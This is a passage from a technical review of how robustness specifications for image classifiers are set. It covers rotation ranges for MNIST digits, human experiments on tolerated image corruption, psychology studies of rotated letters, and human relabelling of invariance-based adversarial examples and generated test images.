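A large gap between classes doesn't mean everything in the gap keeps its label. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from other classes and also far from the rest of its own class. The gap is also an unreliable guide to how much change to use in training. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), the best amount on a two-dimensional dataset was about twice the value derived from class separation, but on CIFAR10 it was less than a fifth of that value.

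A version for rotation would measure the angle between two images instead of their pixel distance. Two images by different writers never match exactly after a rotation, so the calculation needs a tolerance τ for how similar they must be. For images x and x′ with different labels, let

φ(x, x′) = the smallest angle φ, in either direction, for which ‖R_φ x − x′‖ ≤ τ.

If no angle brings the images that close, the pair sets no limit. The overlap limit for the dataset is then

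θ < ½ · (smallest φ(x, x′) over all pairs with different labels).

MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images each of 6 and 9, or 36 million pairs. Comparing every pair at one-degree steps of rotation takes about 13 billion comparisons, which is feasible on modern hardware. The same calculation can set limits for single images: half the rotation angle from a particular 6 to its nearest match in another class is a possible limit for that 6.

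τ is difficult to choose. If it is close to zero, almost no rotated 6 matches a 9, and the calculated range is the full circle. If it is as large as the distance between classes, two different digits match without any rotation, and the limit is zero. For MNIST under the maximum norm, this happens at 0.737. τ could be set to the typical distance between two sixes, but under the maximum norm that distance is probably close to 1, because a small shift of a stroke changes some pixels completely. Another measure of similarity might work better, but it would need evidence that it matches what people see.

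### Collected angles and label-preserving angles

Photographers usually hold the camera level and delete crooked pictures, so the animals in a dataset of dogs and cats will be mostly upright, and RECON would estimate a narrow range of rotations. Augerino might arrive at the full circle from the same photographs, because an upside-down dog doesn't look like an upright cat and no labels conflict. A small network may struggle to fit all the rotated images, however, which would stop θ from growing as far.

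A dog is still a dog upside down, so the narrow range does not mark where the label changes. The wide range may be right about the label, but it is based on finding no conflicts in a dataset that has no upside-down animals, which Wang and colleagues call the extrinsic case. Neither range shows which angles the system will encounter, because those depend on the camera's position and movement.

Better accuracy with a limited range of rotations doesn't show that rotations outside that range change the true label. On CIFAR10, one of Romero and Lohit's networks improved from 86.1% to 88.6% when its layers could give up some of their rotation equivariance. This suggests that treating all angles alike hurts accuracy on mostly upright photographs, where orientation is a useful clue, but the correct label for a capsized ship is still "ship".

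A label can remain recoverable well outside the range covered by the training data. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained small networks on MNIST digits at five angles, from −72 to 72 degrees in steps of 36, and tested them around the full circle. Some of the networks had an internal operation corresponding to a 36-degree turn, which could be repeated to undo larger rotations. These networks had nearly the same accuracy at every angle.

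Dinh and Deny left the digit 9 out of the dataset to avoid confusion with the 6. If they had included it, they could have collected the same angles, but a viewer would have had to choose between 6 and 9 for a 6 rotated by 180 degrees. The range of collected angles therefore doesn't show whether a rotation makes the label ambiguous.

### Networks that confirm their own training

Checking a range by testing whether a trained network gives the same answer throughout it can be circular. Benton and colleagues explain that averaging a network's answers over a limited range of rotations does not in itself make the network invariant over that range. For example, with a range of ±90 degrees, the average for an upright image covers −90 to 90 degrees, while the average for the same image after a quarter turn covers 0 to 180. The network becomes nearly invariant because it is trained on many rotated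 copies with the same label.

The same training can produce a wrong invariance. Suppose a developer assumes that rotation never changes a digit, trains a network on digits at every angle with their original labels, and tests it on other digits labelled the same way. The network will score well, Augerino will learn the full range of rotations, and a verifier may prove that the network still classifies a 6 as a 6 after a half-turn. All three results depend on the developer's assumption, so they are not independent evidence for it. If viewers determine the true label, all three support the wrong label for an upside-down 6.

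Balestriero and colleagues' estimate of how small a crop can get before its label no longer applies may have a similar problem. If their six pretrained networks learned from the usual random crops, they were trained to give a small crop the label of the whole photograph, even when the crop left out the object.

Even a network trained only on upright images can't reliably show where a label changes, because it may fail on rotated images whose labels haven't changed. In Dinh and Deny's experiment, the network without the internal operation lost accuracy sharply beyond 72 degrees, although the digits kept their labels at every angle. To find where a label changes, someone has to label the rotated images without relying on the original label or on a network trained with it.

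## Experiments measuring how much image change people tolerate

Showing changed images to people provides labels that do not come from a trained network. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, used this method to set ranges for vision systems in products such as self-driving cars. Their rule is that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's either. What they call the human-tolerated range extends up to the largest amount of change that does not lower people's measured performance.

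In a 2020 position paper, Hu and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to one street photograph and used an image-quality measure, instead of human participants, to decide when a person would notice. Noise with a variance of up to 0.067 counted as invisible. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original. Both changes violate the requirement that the set of detections stay the same.

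They argued that invisible noise must leave the answer unchanged, but that each kind of visible change needs its own justification. The 2022 experiment was meant to provide one.

### A scale for visible change

The same parameter value can affect two images very differently, for example when a brightness shift is applied to a dark photograph and a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measure the visible change in the image, which they write as Δv, instead of the parameter value.

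Δv combines two existing measures of image quality. Visual Information Fidelity (VIF) estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the changed image and divides it by the estimate for the original. A VIF of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a value above 1 means that the change improved the image. The Visual Signal-to-Noise Ratio (VSNR) is infinite when people can't see the change at all. For an original x and a changed image x′,

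Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1,

Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

Δv ranges from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost). It measures loss over the whole image, but the label may depend on only a small part. If frost completely hides a distant car, Δv can still be moderate.

### The car experiment

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". A noise pattern shown between photographs limited the brain's further processing of each image.

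Hu and colleagues tested eight transformations, selected with a hazard checklist. For each one, they made 1,000 pairs of an original and a changed ImageNet photograph, and five people judged each image. This gave 40,000 answers for changed images and 40,000 for originals. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, so they couldn't recognise a blurred car by remembering the sharp version. A smaller experiment repeated four of the transformations with CIFAR10 photographs.

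The answers set the limits for two requirements. Correctness-preservation concerns accuracy:

accuracy on changed images with Δv ≤ t_c ≥ accuracy on the originals.

Prediction-preservation needs no true labels, because it only asks how often the answer for the changed image agrees with the answer for the original:

agreement for changes with Δv ≤ t_p ≥ agreement for changes with Δv ≤ ε.

Here ε is a very small change, defined as the 5th percentile of changes in the human data. People don't always agree even about nearly identical images, so it would be unfair to require perfect agreement.

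To find t_c, Hu and colleagues sort the pairs into intervals of Δv, smooth the results, and use a one-sided binomial test to compare people's accuracy in each interval with their accuracy on the originals. They find t_p in the same way from the agreement between answers. They describe each threshold as the point where performance drops significantly, but this is hard to reconcile with their printed rule, which picks the first interval where p_k, "the probability that" accuracy is below the original level, is at least 0.05. If p_k is an ordinary p-value, this is the first interval without a significant drop, which can't be the intention. Checking the published code would help anyone repeating the procedure.

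| Transformation | ImageNet: t_c | ImageNet: t_p | CIFAR10: t_c | CIFAR10: t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

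For brightness on ImageNet, the text of the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86, while its table gives 0.87 for both.

Most of the ImageNet thresholds are very high. For Gaussian noise, people's accuracy held up until the photographs had lost about 91% of their visual information, as measured by VIF. The thresholds also depend on the images. The threshold for JPEG compression is 0.94 on ImageNet but 0.60 on CIFAR10, whose images are much smaller and blurrier. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, neither figure would therefore suit a new camera without another experiment.

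They checked whether the thresholds carry over to other photographs from the same source. Two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave curves close to the one for the full set. This is encouraging, but the curves were bound to be fairly similar, because each subset is part of the full set and the two share at least a fifth of its images.

### No network passed

Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers on the car task, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This did not surprise them, because the networks' training had not covered the whole range of changes that people tolerate.

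Some of the failures were substantial. One CIFAR10 network lost 8 percentage points of accuracy under contrast changes. Others were tiny and had a lot to do with the test. A network passes only if

(accuracy on originals − accuracy on changed images) + 1.645·σ ≤ 0,

where σ is the uncertainty of the difference. For ResNet50 with Gaussian noise, the difference was 0.45 points and σ was 0.61 points, so the sum came to about 1.45. A network with exactly the same accuracy on both sets would fail too, because σ is never zero in practice. At this level of uncertainty, ResNet50 would have had to score a full point higher on the noisy images than on the originals, where it already scored 99.5%. It could hardly have passed.

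Several ImageNet networks slightly exceeded the prediction-preservation target, though not by enough for 95% confidence. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the requirements can be met. That seems fair, but a test that allowed a small fixed loss of accuracy would more clearly separate weak networks from nearly perfect ones.

### A larger study with 16 classes

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to 7,718 people and 14 kinds of image corruption, including several types of blur and noise. People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, but chose among 16 categories. A random guess is right about 6% of the time in this task, compared with 50% in the car task, so it is easier to detect when people can no longer recognize the object.

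It doesn't set a threshold. For each corruption, Shen and colleagues draw a curve s(v) of accuracy against visual change and average it over the whole scale:

R = ∫ s(v) dv, for v from 0 to 1.

They use a slightly simpler Δv, max(0, 1 − VIF), which omits the VSNR check for invisible changes. To compare a network with people, they take the area between the two curves where the human curve is higher and divide it by the total area under the human curve. They subtract the result from 1, so a network scores 1 only if it is at least as good as people at every level of change.

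With Gaussian noise, no network reached a score of 1 for accuracy, and three of the 21 reached it for consistency. Those three were also more accurate than people at Δv above 0.85. The noisy photographs therefore still contained enough information to identify many objects after people had begun to fail. If the true label is defined by the object in the source photograph, a range that stops where people fail may be too narrow.

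For a specification, the shape of the human accuracy curves is more useful than the average. Accuracy falls slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point, which is around 0.8 for uniform noise. An engineer could end the range before that point, but would still have to decide how much loss of accuracy to accept, because the curve is already falling there.

The study also found that the human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur, so running one experiment per group may save money. Shen and colleagues propose finding such groups by showing people pairs of corrupted images and asking whether both have the same corruption. This takes about five minutes, compared with more than five hours for a full experiment. The groups did not hold for the networks, most of which came closer to human performance with uniform noise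 than with Gaussian noise. A network therefore needs a separate test for each kind of noise, even if the human limit carries over from one kind to another.

Hu and colleagues suggested that training on the full range might help networks meet their requirements, and results from Shen and colleagues give this some support. Shen and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 images, and its score relative to people rose from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur. These gains are large for so little training, but both scores are still well below 1.

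### Rotated letters and digits

Neither study covers rotation. VIF models a change as a local weakening of the image plus added noise, and Shen and colleagues write that suitable measures for geometric changes need further research. Rotating a photograph by 10 degrees puts a different part of the scene at most locations in the frame, so VIF would probably show a large loss even though a viewer can still see nearly everything.

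Psychologists have studied rotated characters for decades, mostly to find out how the brain recognises shapes. In *Decisions about identity and orientation of rotated letters and digits*, Corballis, Zbrodoff and colleagues (1978) showed the printed characters G, J, R, 2, 5 and 7, both normal and mirrored, in steps of 60 degrees around the full circle.

In the first experiment, eight students named the characters aloud. None made more than three errors in 144 trials, and the angle had no significant effect on how quickly they named the normal characters. In another experiment, 12 people looked for one character at a time and pressed a button to show whether it had appeared. With normal characters, they made errors on 0.69% of the trials at 0 degrees, 1.39% at 60 degrees and 0.69% at 180 degrees. The angle affected their speed this time, but hardly affected their accuracy.

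If the true label is what a viewer would call the image, this suggests that a 2 or a 5 keeps its label at every rotation angle. The 7 is less certain. Upside down it looks rather like a slanted L, but L was not among the six characters, so participants had no reason to answer "L". A system that reads number plates has to distinguish 7 from L, so the result for 7 may not apply to it.

The experiments did not include 6 or 9. Corballis and colleagues do note that people need to know the orientation to tell b, d, p and q apart, that an M can look like an inverted W, and that a d turned by 90 degrees is as plausibly a p. A d upside down is a p, just as a 6 upside down is a 9, so by analogy the label of a 6 should become doubtful at around 90 degrees. To find out where the doubt begins, someone would have to show people rotated sixes and let them answer "6", "9" or "can't tell".

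The angle at which a character stops looking upright may depend on its shape. In *Mental rotation and perceptual uprightness* (Hock and Tromley, 1978), nine people saw six letters rotated in steps of 36 degrees and decided whether each was normal or mirrored. Hock and Tromley assumed that a letter looks upright as long as its usual top and bottom are still its highest and lowest points. This holds for a long, narrow L even at 72 degrees, and for an F at 36 degrees but not at 72. For a perfectly round G, it already fails at 36. Consistent with this assumption, response times rose steadily with rotation from the start for the round letters, but stayed nearly flat at small angles for the others.

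People also seemed to tolerate more tilt of the F in one direction than the other, though this result just missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, a symmetric range such as ±30 degrees is a poor fit even for a single letter. The measured angles are probably too strict as limits for recognition, because the task was to spot mirrored letters, which is harder than naming them. Even then, the error rate rose only from 3.4% for upright letters to 11.8% for upside-down ones.

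Longer texts are more sensitive to rotation than single characters. Koriat and Norman (1989) describe the identification of single characters as largely indifferent to orientation, but the reading of words and sentences as greatly impaired by rotation. Corballis and colleagues mention an earlier study in which each letter in a string took 134 milliseconds longer to name when it was upside down. A rotation range measured on single digits may therefore not hold for whole house numbers.

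### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used 3D models of 51 objects without a background and rotated them in all three dimensions. Their 147 images show each object upright and in one or two unusual poses. Each of the 24 participants judged 49 images, choosing between the correct name and a wrong one suggested by a neural network. Half the participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed immediately by a flickering pattern. All participants later saw the same images again without a time limit.

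| Viewing time | Correct, upright | Correct, unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 98.0% | 98.9% |

With unlimited time, people took about 2 seconds on average, and the unusual poses did not affect their accuracy. At 150 milliseconds, the same poses lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points. A range that ends where people's accuracy drops would therefore include these poses if it were based on the unlimited-time experiment, but exclude many of them if it were based on the 150-millisecond one.

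Offering only two answers also inflates accuracy. If people who don't recognise an object guess between the two names, 69.8% correct means they recognised only about 40% of the objects.

These results don't provide a maximum rotation angle, because Ollikka and colleagues chose the poses partly by whether a network had recognised them and did not vary the rotation systematically. They explain that systematic variation is hard to test with people, because someone who has recognised an object in one position finds it easier to recognise in another. They also found that the difficult rotations depend on the object. Many of the hard images show a long object, such as a corkscrew, end-on, but a jellyfish and a parachute were hard even when rotated only within the picture plane.

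In *Recognition thresholds for plane-rotated pictures of familiar objects*, Lawson and Jolicoeur measured how long people need to see a picture before they can pick the object's name from a list of 126. For almost all the objects tested, people needed more time when the picture was rotated within its plane. In an earlier experiment with briefly shown pictures, they found that the effect of rotation also depends on how similar the wrong answers look to the right one. A rotation range measured by asking people to choose between a dog and a teapot could therefore be too wide for a system that has to tell a dog from a wolf.

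A longer response time does not show that the label has changed. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites an experiment in which recognition time rose in proportion to the angle from upright. If people eventually give the right answer at every angle, rotation has not changed the label. The extra time matters only under the task reading, for instance if the system replaces a driver who has to react within a second.

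### How viewing time shifts the limit

Both Hu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues showed each image for only 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between people and networks fairer. Most image classifiers process an image in a single pass, while people can keep looking and reconsider, and the short exposure limits this advantage. Hu and colleagues also showed the original images for 200 milliseconds, so their thresholds measure the effect of the change and not of the short exposure alone.

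But the true label doesn't depend on whether the comparison is fair to the network. A specification requires the answer "car" for a blurred photograph because the photograph shows a car, and the best evidence of what it shows comes from people who have time to look. The participants would probably have tolerated more change if they had had more time, so the thresholds may be too low in this respect, although Ollikka and colleagues tested poses and not blur. Thresholds that are too low are less dangerous than thresholds that are too high, because a range that is too narrow doesn't require wrong answers.

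### From average performance to every image

Averaging pushes the thresholds in the other direction. The standard specification requires the original label for every change in the range, so it is wrong if even one change removes the object, and average accuracy can still meet the threshold when that happens.

Suppose that people are right about 95% of the original photographs, and that the researchers divide 1,000 changed photographs evenly into 40 intervals of Δv. Each interval then contains 25 photographs and 125 answers. With a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level, 11 or more errors count as a significant drop, but 10 do not, even though 10 errors mean an accuracy of only 92%. If the car has vanished completely from one of the 25 photographs and viewers guess, the expected number of errors rises from 6.25 to 8.5. The test would miss this about three times in four. A range that passes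 could therefore still contain many photographs without a recognisable car. (Smoothing the results across intervals, as Hu and colleagues do, helps with gradual declines but can't show which photographs have failed.)

The car task also hides some losses of recognition. A photograph of a dog blurred beyond recognition still counts as correct if people answer "not car". Half of the photographs show no car, so a drop in accuracy on the car photographs lowers the average by only half as much. This may be one reason why the limit for defocus blur is as high as 0.98. Using that limit for a network that has to identify dog breeds would be a mistake.

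People's answers can change even when their accuracy doesn't. For contrast on ImageNet, accuracy stayed the same up to 0.77, but agreement with the answers for the original photographs had already dropped at 0.28. Some photographs must have become easier to judge and others harder. The stricter limit, 0.28, is safer for a specification, though it is also an average.

Hu and colleagues write that their approach concerns typical cases in real use, not corner cases, and they also test networks on average performance. Shen and colleagues distinguish their average-case measure from worst-case robustness, and they recruited thousands of people to estimate the average better. Using averages is reasonable for their own requirements, which compare one average with another. The problem arises when an engineer copies t_c into a verifier's specification, where the same number becomes a claim about every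 change to an image.

### When a drop is not significant

An experiment that finds no significant drop in accuracy may simply have been too small to detect one. In the example above, three errors in 25 answers would not be significant, even though accuracy would be only 88%. This creates a perverse incentive to run small experiments, because with fewer participants the test detects only larger drops, and the resulting range tends to be wider.

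Researchers can first decide how much loss in accuracy is acceptable, for example 2 percentage points, and then extend the range only as long as the data show with 95% confidence that the loss is smaller than that. With this method, a small experiment produces a narrow range, and adding participants can widen it.

The same approach works for individual images. Researchers could draw changed images at random from the range, show each to several people with no time limit, and count the images that most viewers no longer give the original label. As in random tests of a network, if they found none among about 3,000 images, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand images in the range has lost its label. A study of this size is feasible, since Hu and colleagues collected 80,000 answers, but some images in the range could still have lost their label.

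Researchers could find the limit for one photograph by starting with its most degraded version and improving it step by step until viewers recognise the object. The reverse order would not work, because people who have seen the clear version know what to look for. Each person can only do this once per photograph, so testing a whole dataset would take a lot of work. Testing a few hundred photographs would show how much the limits differ between images, and the engineer could then choose a low value, such as one that 99% of the measured limits exceed.

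### Turning Δv into parameter values

Verifiers work with brightness shifts and blur widths, not with Δv. A limit t on visual change therefore has to become a parameter range for each image:

C(x) = the set of all c for which Δv(x, T(x, c)) ≤ t.

Hu and colleagues (2020) found such a range for noise by trying one value after another, and suggested binary search as an alternative. Binary search works only if Δv rises steadily with the parameter, which it doesn't always do. Brightening a dark photograph may improve it at first, leaving Δv at zero, and then ruin it as more pixels turn white. As with clipping, the limits for brightening and darkening differ between photographs, so a single symmetric range would discard much of what the experiment found.

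Testing values one by one also leaves the values between them unchecked, and only a bound on how fast Δv can change would cover those. Stopping a little short of the limit is a practical substitute.

When a transformation has several parameters, as colour jitter does with brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, many combinations can produce the same Δv. The permitted combinations then form an irregular region, but most specifications set a minimum and a maximum for each parameter, which defines a box. A box that fits inside the region excludes some changes that people tolerate, and one that encloses the region includes some that they don't.

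Gaussian noise needs a different form of specification because its variance does not determine the changed image. Every pixel receives its own random value, so a variance of 0.01 can in principle produce any image, though most are extremely unlikely. The engineer can fix one noise pattern and vary only its strength, which tests very little, or require the network to be correct with a stated probability over random patterns.

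## Human relabelling of images inside a certified range

People can also check a range that someone has already chosen. An auditor shows them images from inside the range, without the original label, and asks what they see. Suppose a verifier has proved that a network's answer stays the same throughout the range. If people agree that one of the images shows something else, the network is provably wrong about that image.

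### Two ways to fail inside a norm ball

Tramèr and colleagues carried out such an audit on norm balls around MNIST digits. They distinguish two kinds of adversarial example, meaning an image that an attacker has changed so that the network gets it wrong. Let x be a correctly classified image and O(x) its true label according to people. A sensitivity-based adversarial example is a changed image x* for which

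‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x*) ≠ f(x).

The definition assumes that such a small change leaves the true label alone, so the network's new answer must be wrong. An invariance-based adversarial example is a changed image for which

‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x*) = f(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x),

where O(x*) must be a real class and not the garbage class. Here the digit has changed but the network's answer hasn't.

A verifier checks only for sensitivity-based examples. If it proves that a ball contains none, the network gives every image in the ball the original label, so any image there that people read as another digit is an invariance-based example. The auditor can therefore search for such images without running the network, and reuse them to audit every network certified for that ball.

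Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), without limiting the size of the change. They built a network that can also run backwards, from output to image. Its output consists of the class scores and many other numbers that the classifier ignores. They combined the scores of one photograph with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

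Tramèr and colleagues object that an attack without a size limit is trivial, because any ordinary 7 that the network mistakes for an 8 would count as a changed 8. So an audit of a range has to use images from inside that range.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple network that is robust for a bad reason. The network turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then classifies the result. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of almost 0.5 rarely affect its classification. But grey strokes with a value of 0.49 could turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader. The network removes these strokes before it classifies the image, so it still outputs 1.

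### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues look for small changes that turn an image of one digit into another. They start with training images of other digits, which they rotate by up to 20 degrees, shift by up to 6 pixels, shear by up to 20% and resize by up to 50%, and look for the version closest to the original image. They then move each pixel of the original towards this match as far as ε allows. They also choose the target digit, so a 1, for example, always becomes a 7 or a 4.

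The search relies on the assumption that these rotations, shifts and shears preserve the label within the wide semantic parameter ranges that the researchers chose by judgement. A 20-degree rotation and a 20% shear together can make an upright stroke lean by about 31 degrees. The assumption does little harm here, because people label the final images and the researchers dropped any candidate that violated it, so a bad match only wastes an attempt. With a verifier's specification, nobody checks the images afterwards to catch such errors.

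The researchers made 100 changed digits for each attack. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on the change. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people gave the digit the same new label. The unmodified digits served as a control. People labelled 98 of the 100 unanimously, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

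| Method | Relabelled at ε = 0.3 | Relabelled at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | 21% | 37% |
| Editing by hand | 26% | 88% |

The 21% may be too high. The 2019 paper by Jacobsen and colleagues describes the same experiment at ε = 0.3, and its table also gives 21%, but according to its text only 14 of the 100 images met the 70% rule. The table and text also differ (55% and 48 images) for another attack, which limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. The higher figures may include images for which a new digit was the most common answer without reaching 70%.

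In another respect, the percentages are too low, because the search can miss an image in the ball that has a different label. At ε = 0.4, the automated search found a label change for 37 digits in 100, while a person with an image editor found one for 44 in 50. A radius of 0.4 is therefore too large for most MNIST digits.

The result for 0.3 also shows that keeping the radius within the overlap limit doesn't guarantee agreement with human labels. Balls of radius 0.3 around MNIST training images of different classes don't overlap, but a classifier that satisfied the specification at that radius would disagree with people about some of the images.

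### A certified network that disagrees with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, meaning that for 87% of the test digits, a proof guarantees that the network gives the original label to every image in the ball. On the 100 automated images for this radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, much as the proof would suggest. It agreed with human labellers on only 63% of them (60% according to the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but its specification required the wrong label for many of these images.

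Ordinary networks agreed with the new human labels more often than robust ones did. An undefended network gave the new label to 51% of the relabelled images that the automated search had made at ε = 0.4, while Binary-ABS, a network designed to be robust, gave it to 8%. In the usual robustness test, which counts the original label as correct, Binary-ABS scored 60% at this radius and the undefended network 0%. The 51% and 8% figures come from only 37 images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing values of ε and found that agreement with people fell as ε rose.

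A network can learn to be this robust because the MNIST training set contains few counterexamples. Its digits are centred and tidy, so few of them resemble the in-between shapes from the experiment. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the training digits slightly, robustness at large values of ε became harder to learn, and the networks' labels matched people's more often. The added rotations presumably brought digits of different classes closer together, so more of the norm balls conflicted. The networks trained for large changes still matched people's labels less often than the undefended network did.

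Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to train a network to resist both sensitivity-based and invariance-based examples. They produced 500 changed digits with the automated search, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each. They then tested the network on sensitivity-based examples at ε = 0.3 and on the handmade digits from the earlier experiment.

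| Training | Ordinary digits | Sensitivity-based examples | Handmade invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| With sensitivity-based examples | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| With both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gives a reasonable compromise but doesn't remove the conflict, since the standard network is still the best on the handmade digits. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network on changed digits, its accuracy on ordinary digits was 95.0% with labels from people, but only 7.9% with the labels that the search algorithm had assigned.

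### Why a better distance measure is hard to find

Constructing a distance measure that respects the true label, to use in place of the maximum norm, is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Tramèr and colleagues prove this in a lemma for measures they call aligned, under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class.

The proof turns the distance measure into a classifier that stores one labelled example of each digit and gives a new image the label of the nearest example. If the new image is a 6, alignment guarantees that the stored 6 is closer than the other nine examples, so the label is always right. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned measure in which the distance between two images is 0 if they have the same label and 1 if they don't.

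The lemma applies to any measure of image change, including the visual-change score Δv used to set the human-tolerated ranges. No threshold on such a score can admit every harmless change and exclude every harmful one for all images, unless the score is already enough to solve the task.

A range can be safe and still leave out some harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that is almost invisible. A Euclidean ball around the original photograph that is small enough to exclude the pineapple version also excludes the noisy version.

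### From norm balls to rotation and brightness

The same audit works for semantic ranges, but its percentages don't apply to them. In a norm ball, an editor can erase one stroke and draw another, so almost any digit can become some other digit if ε is large enough. A rotation can't add or remove strokes, and most digits don't turn into another digit at any angle. The share of relabelled images would probably be much lower for rotation, and most of them would be of a few digits such as 6 and 9. Rotation can turn those digits completely into another digit, though, whereas edits within a norm ball often leave grey traces of the original.

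Jacobsen and colleagues noticed in 2019 that some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others, and concluded that a single radius for the whole dataset may be hard to set. A single rotation range may be hard to set too, because turning a digit upside down changes a 6 into a 9 but leaves a 0 as a 0.

A rotation range is also much easier to search than a norm ball, where the gap between 37% and 88% shows how much the result depends on who or what does the searching. Rotation has only one parameter, so the auditor can cover the range. Covering ±30 degrees in one-degree steps takes 61 images per digit, and each viewer should see only one of them. A camera movement has six parameters, which makes a full grid impractical, so the auditor has to use a search instead.

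The lemma also matters much less here, because finding the label-preserving angles of one particular 6 doesn't require a distance measure that works for all images. A few people can look at rotated copies of that 6 instead. But someone has to repeat this for other digits, or argue that the ones people saw are representative.

### Checks on automatically generated test images

Software testers have a similar problem. A test generator changes an image until the classifier's answer differs from the original label, then reports a failure. But the image may now belong to another class, in which case the classifier may be right. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) use a typical method in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*. For each changed image, they subtract the highest score of any other class from the score of the expected class. They keep the images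 with the lowest differences, change them further, and stop when a difference falls below zero.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, asked 220 people to check the output of five generators. The starting images all showed the digit 5 in the digit datasets and pizza in ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet, and two people judged each image. For digits, they could choose any of the ten classes or answer that the image showed no digit. The table gives the share of valid images that kept their label, where both people agreed.

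| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Lighting, or patches of the image | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Individual pixels, by adding noise | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | The code from which a generative model draws the image | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | The early layers of a generative model | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | The curves that outline the digit | 93% | 9% | – |

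For house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their label. If a tester counted every misclassified image as an error, most of the reported errors on valid images would be doubtful.

The two people disagreed about roughly a quarter to a third of the house-number images, and Riccio and Tonella left those images out. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing generators, but it removes the most ambiguous cases. In an audit of a parameter range, an image that one person calls a 5 and another calls a 6 is evidence that the range may be too wide.

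Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, which test whether an image resembles the training data. The validators matched people's judgement of validity 78% of the time, but they don't check the label. Both accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, although only 9% of the valid ones that people agreed on were still a 5. An image that has changed from a 5 to a convincing 1 can pass because it still resembles the training data.

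Later generators seem to preserve labels better, at least for photographs. Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of generative model on five tasks, using 364 human judges. On the harder datasets, diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, produced up to 80% more valid images with the right label than the older models. *DILLEMA* (2025), which combines diffusion with language models, reports that people found a changed label in one of 300 generated images.

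*DILLEMA*'s results for driving scenes depend on the object. People judged that the road was still there in 98.9% of the images and the vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian rate is the most important of the three for a driving system, but it has the weakest evidence. It comes from 13 usable answers, two of which were negative, so the true rate of lost pedestrians could be as high as 41% at 95% confidence.

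### Thresholds from human judgement in text

Researchers who attack text classifiers have used human judgements to correct the range of allowed changes. Their attacks replace words with supposed synonyms until, for example, the classifier labels a positive film review as negative. A similarity threshold limits which replacements the attack may use, much as a parameter range limits the angle of a rotation.

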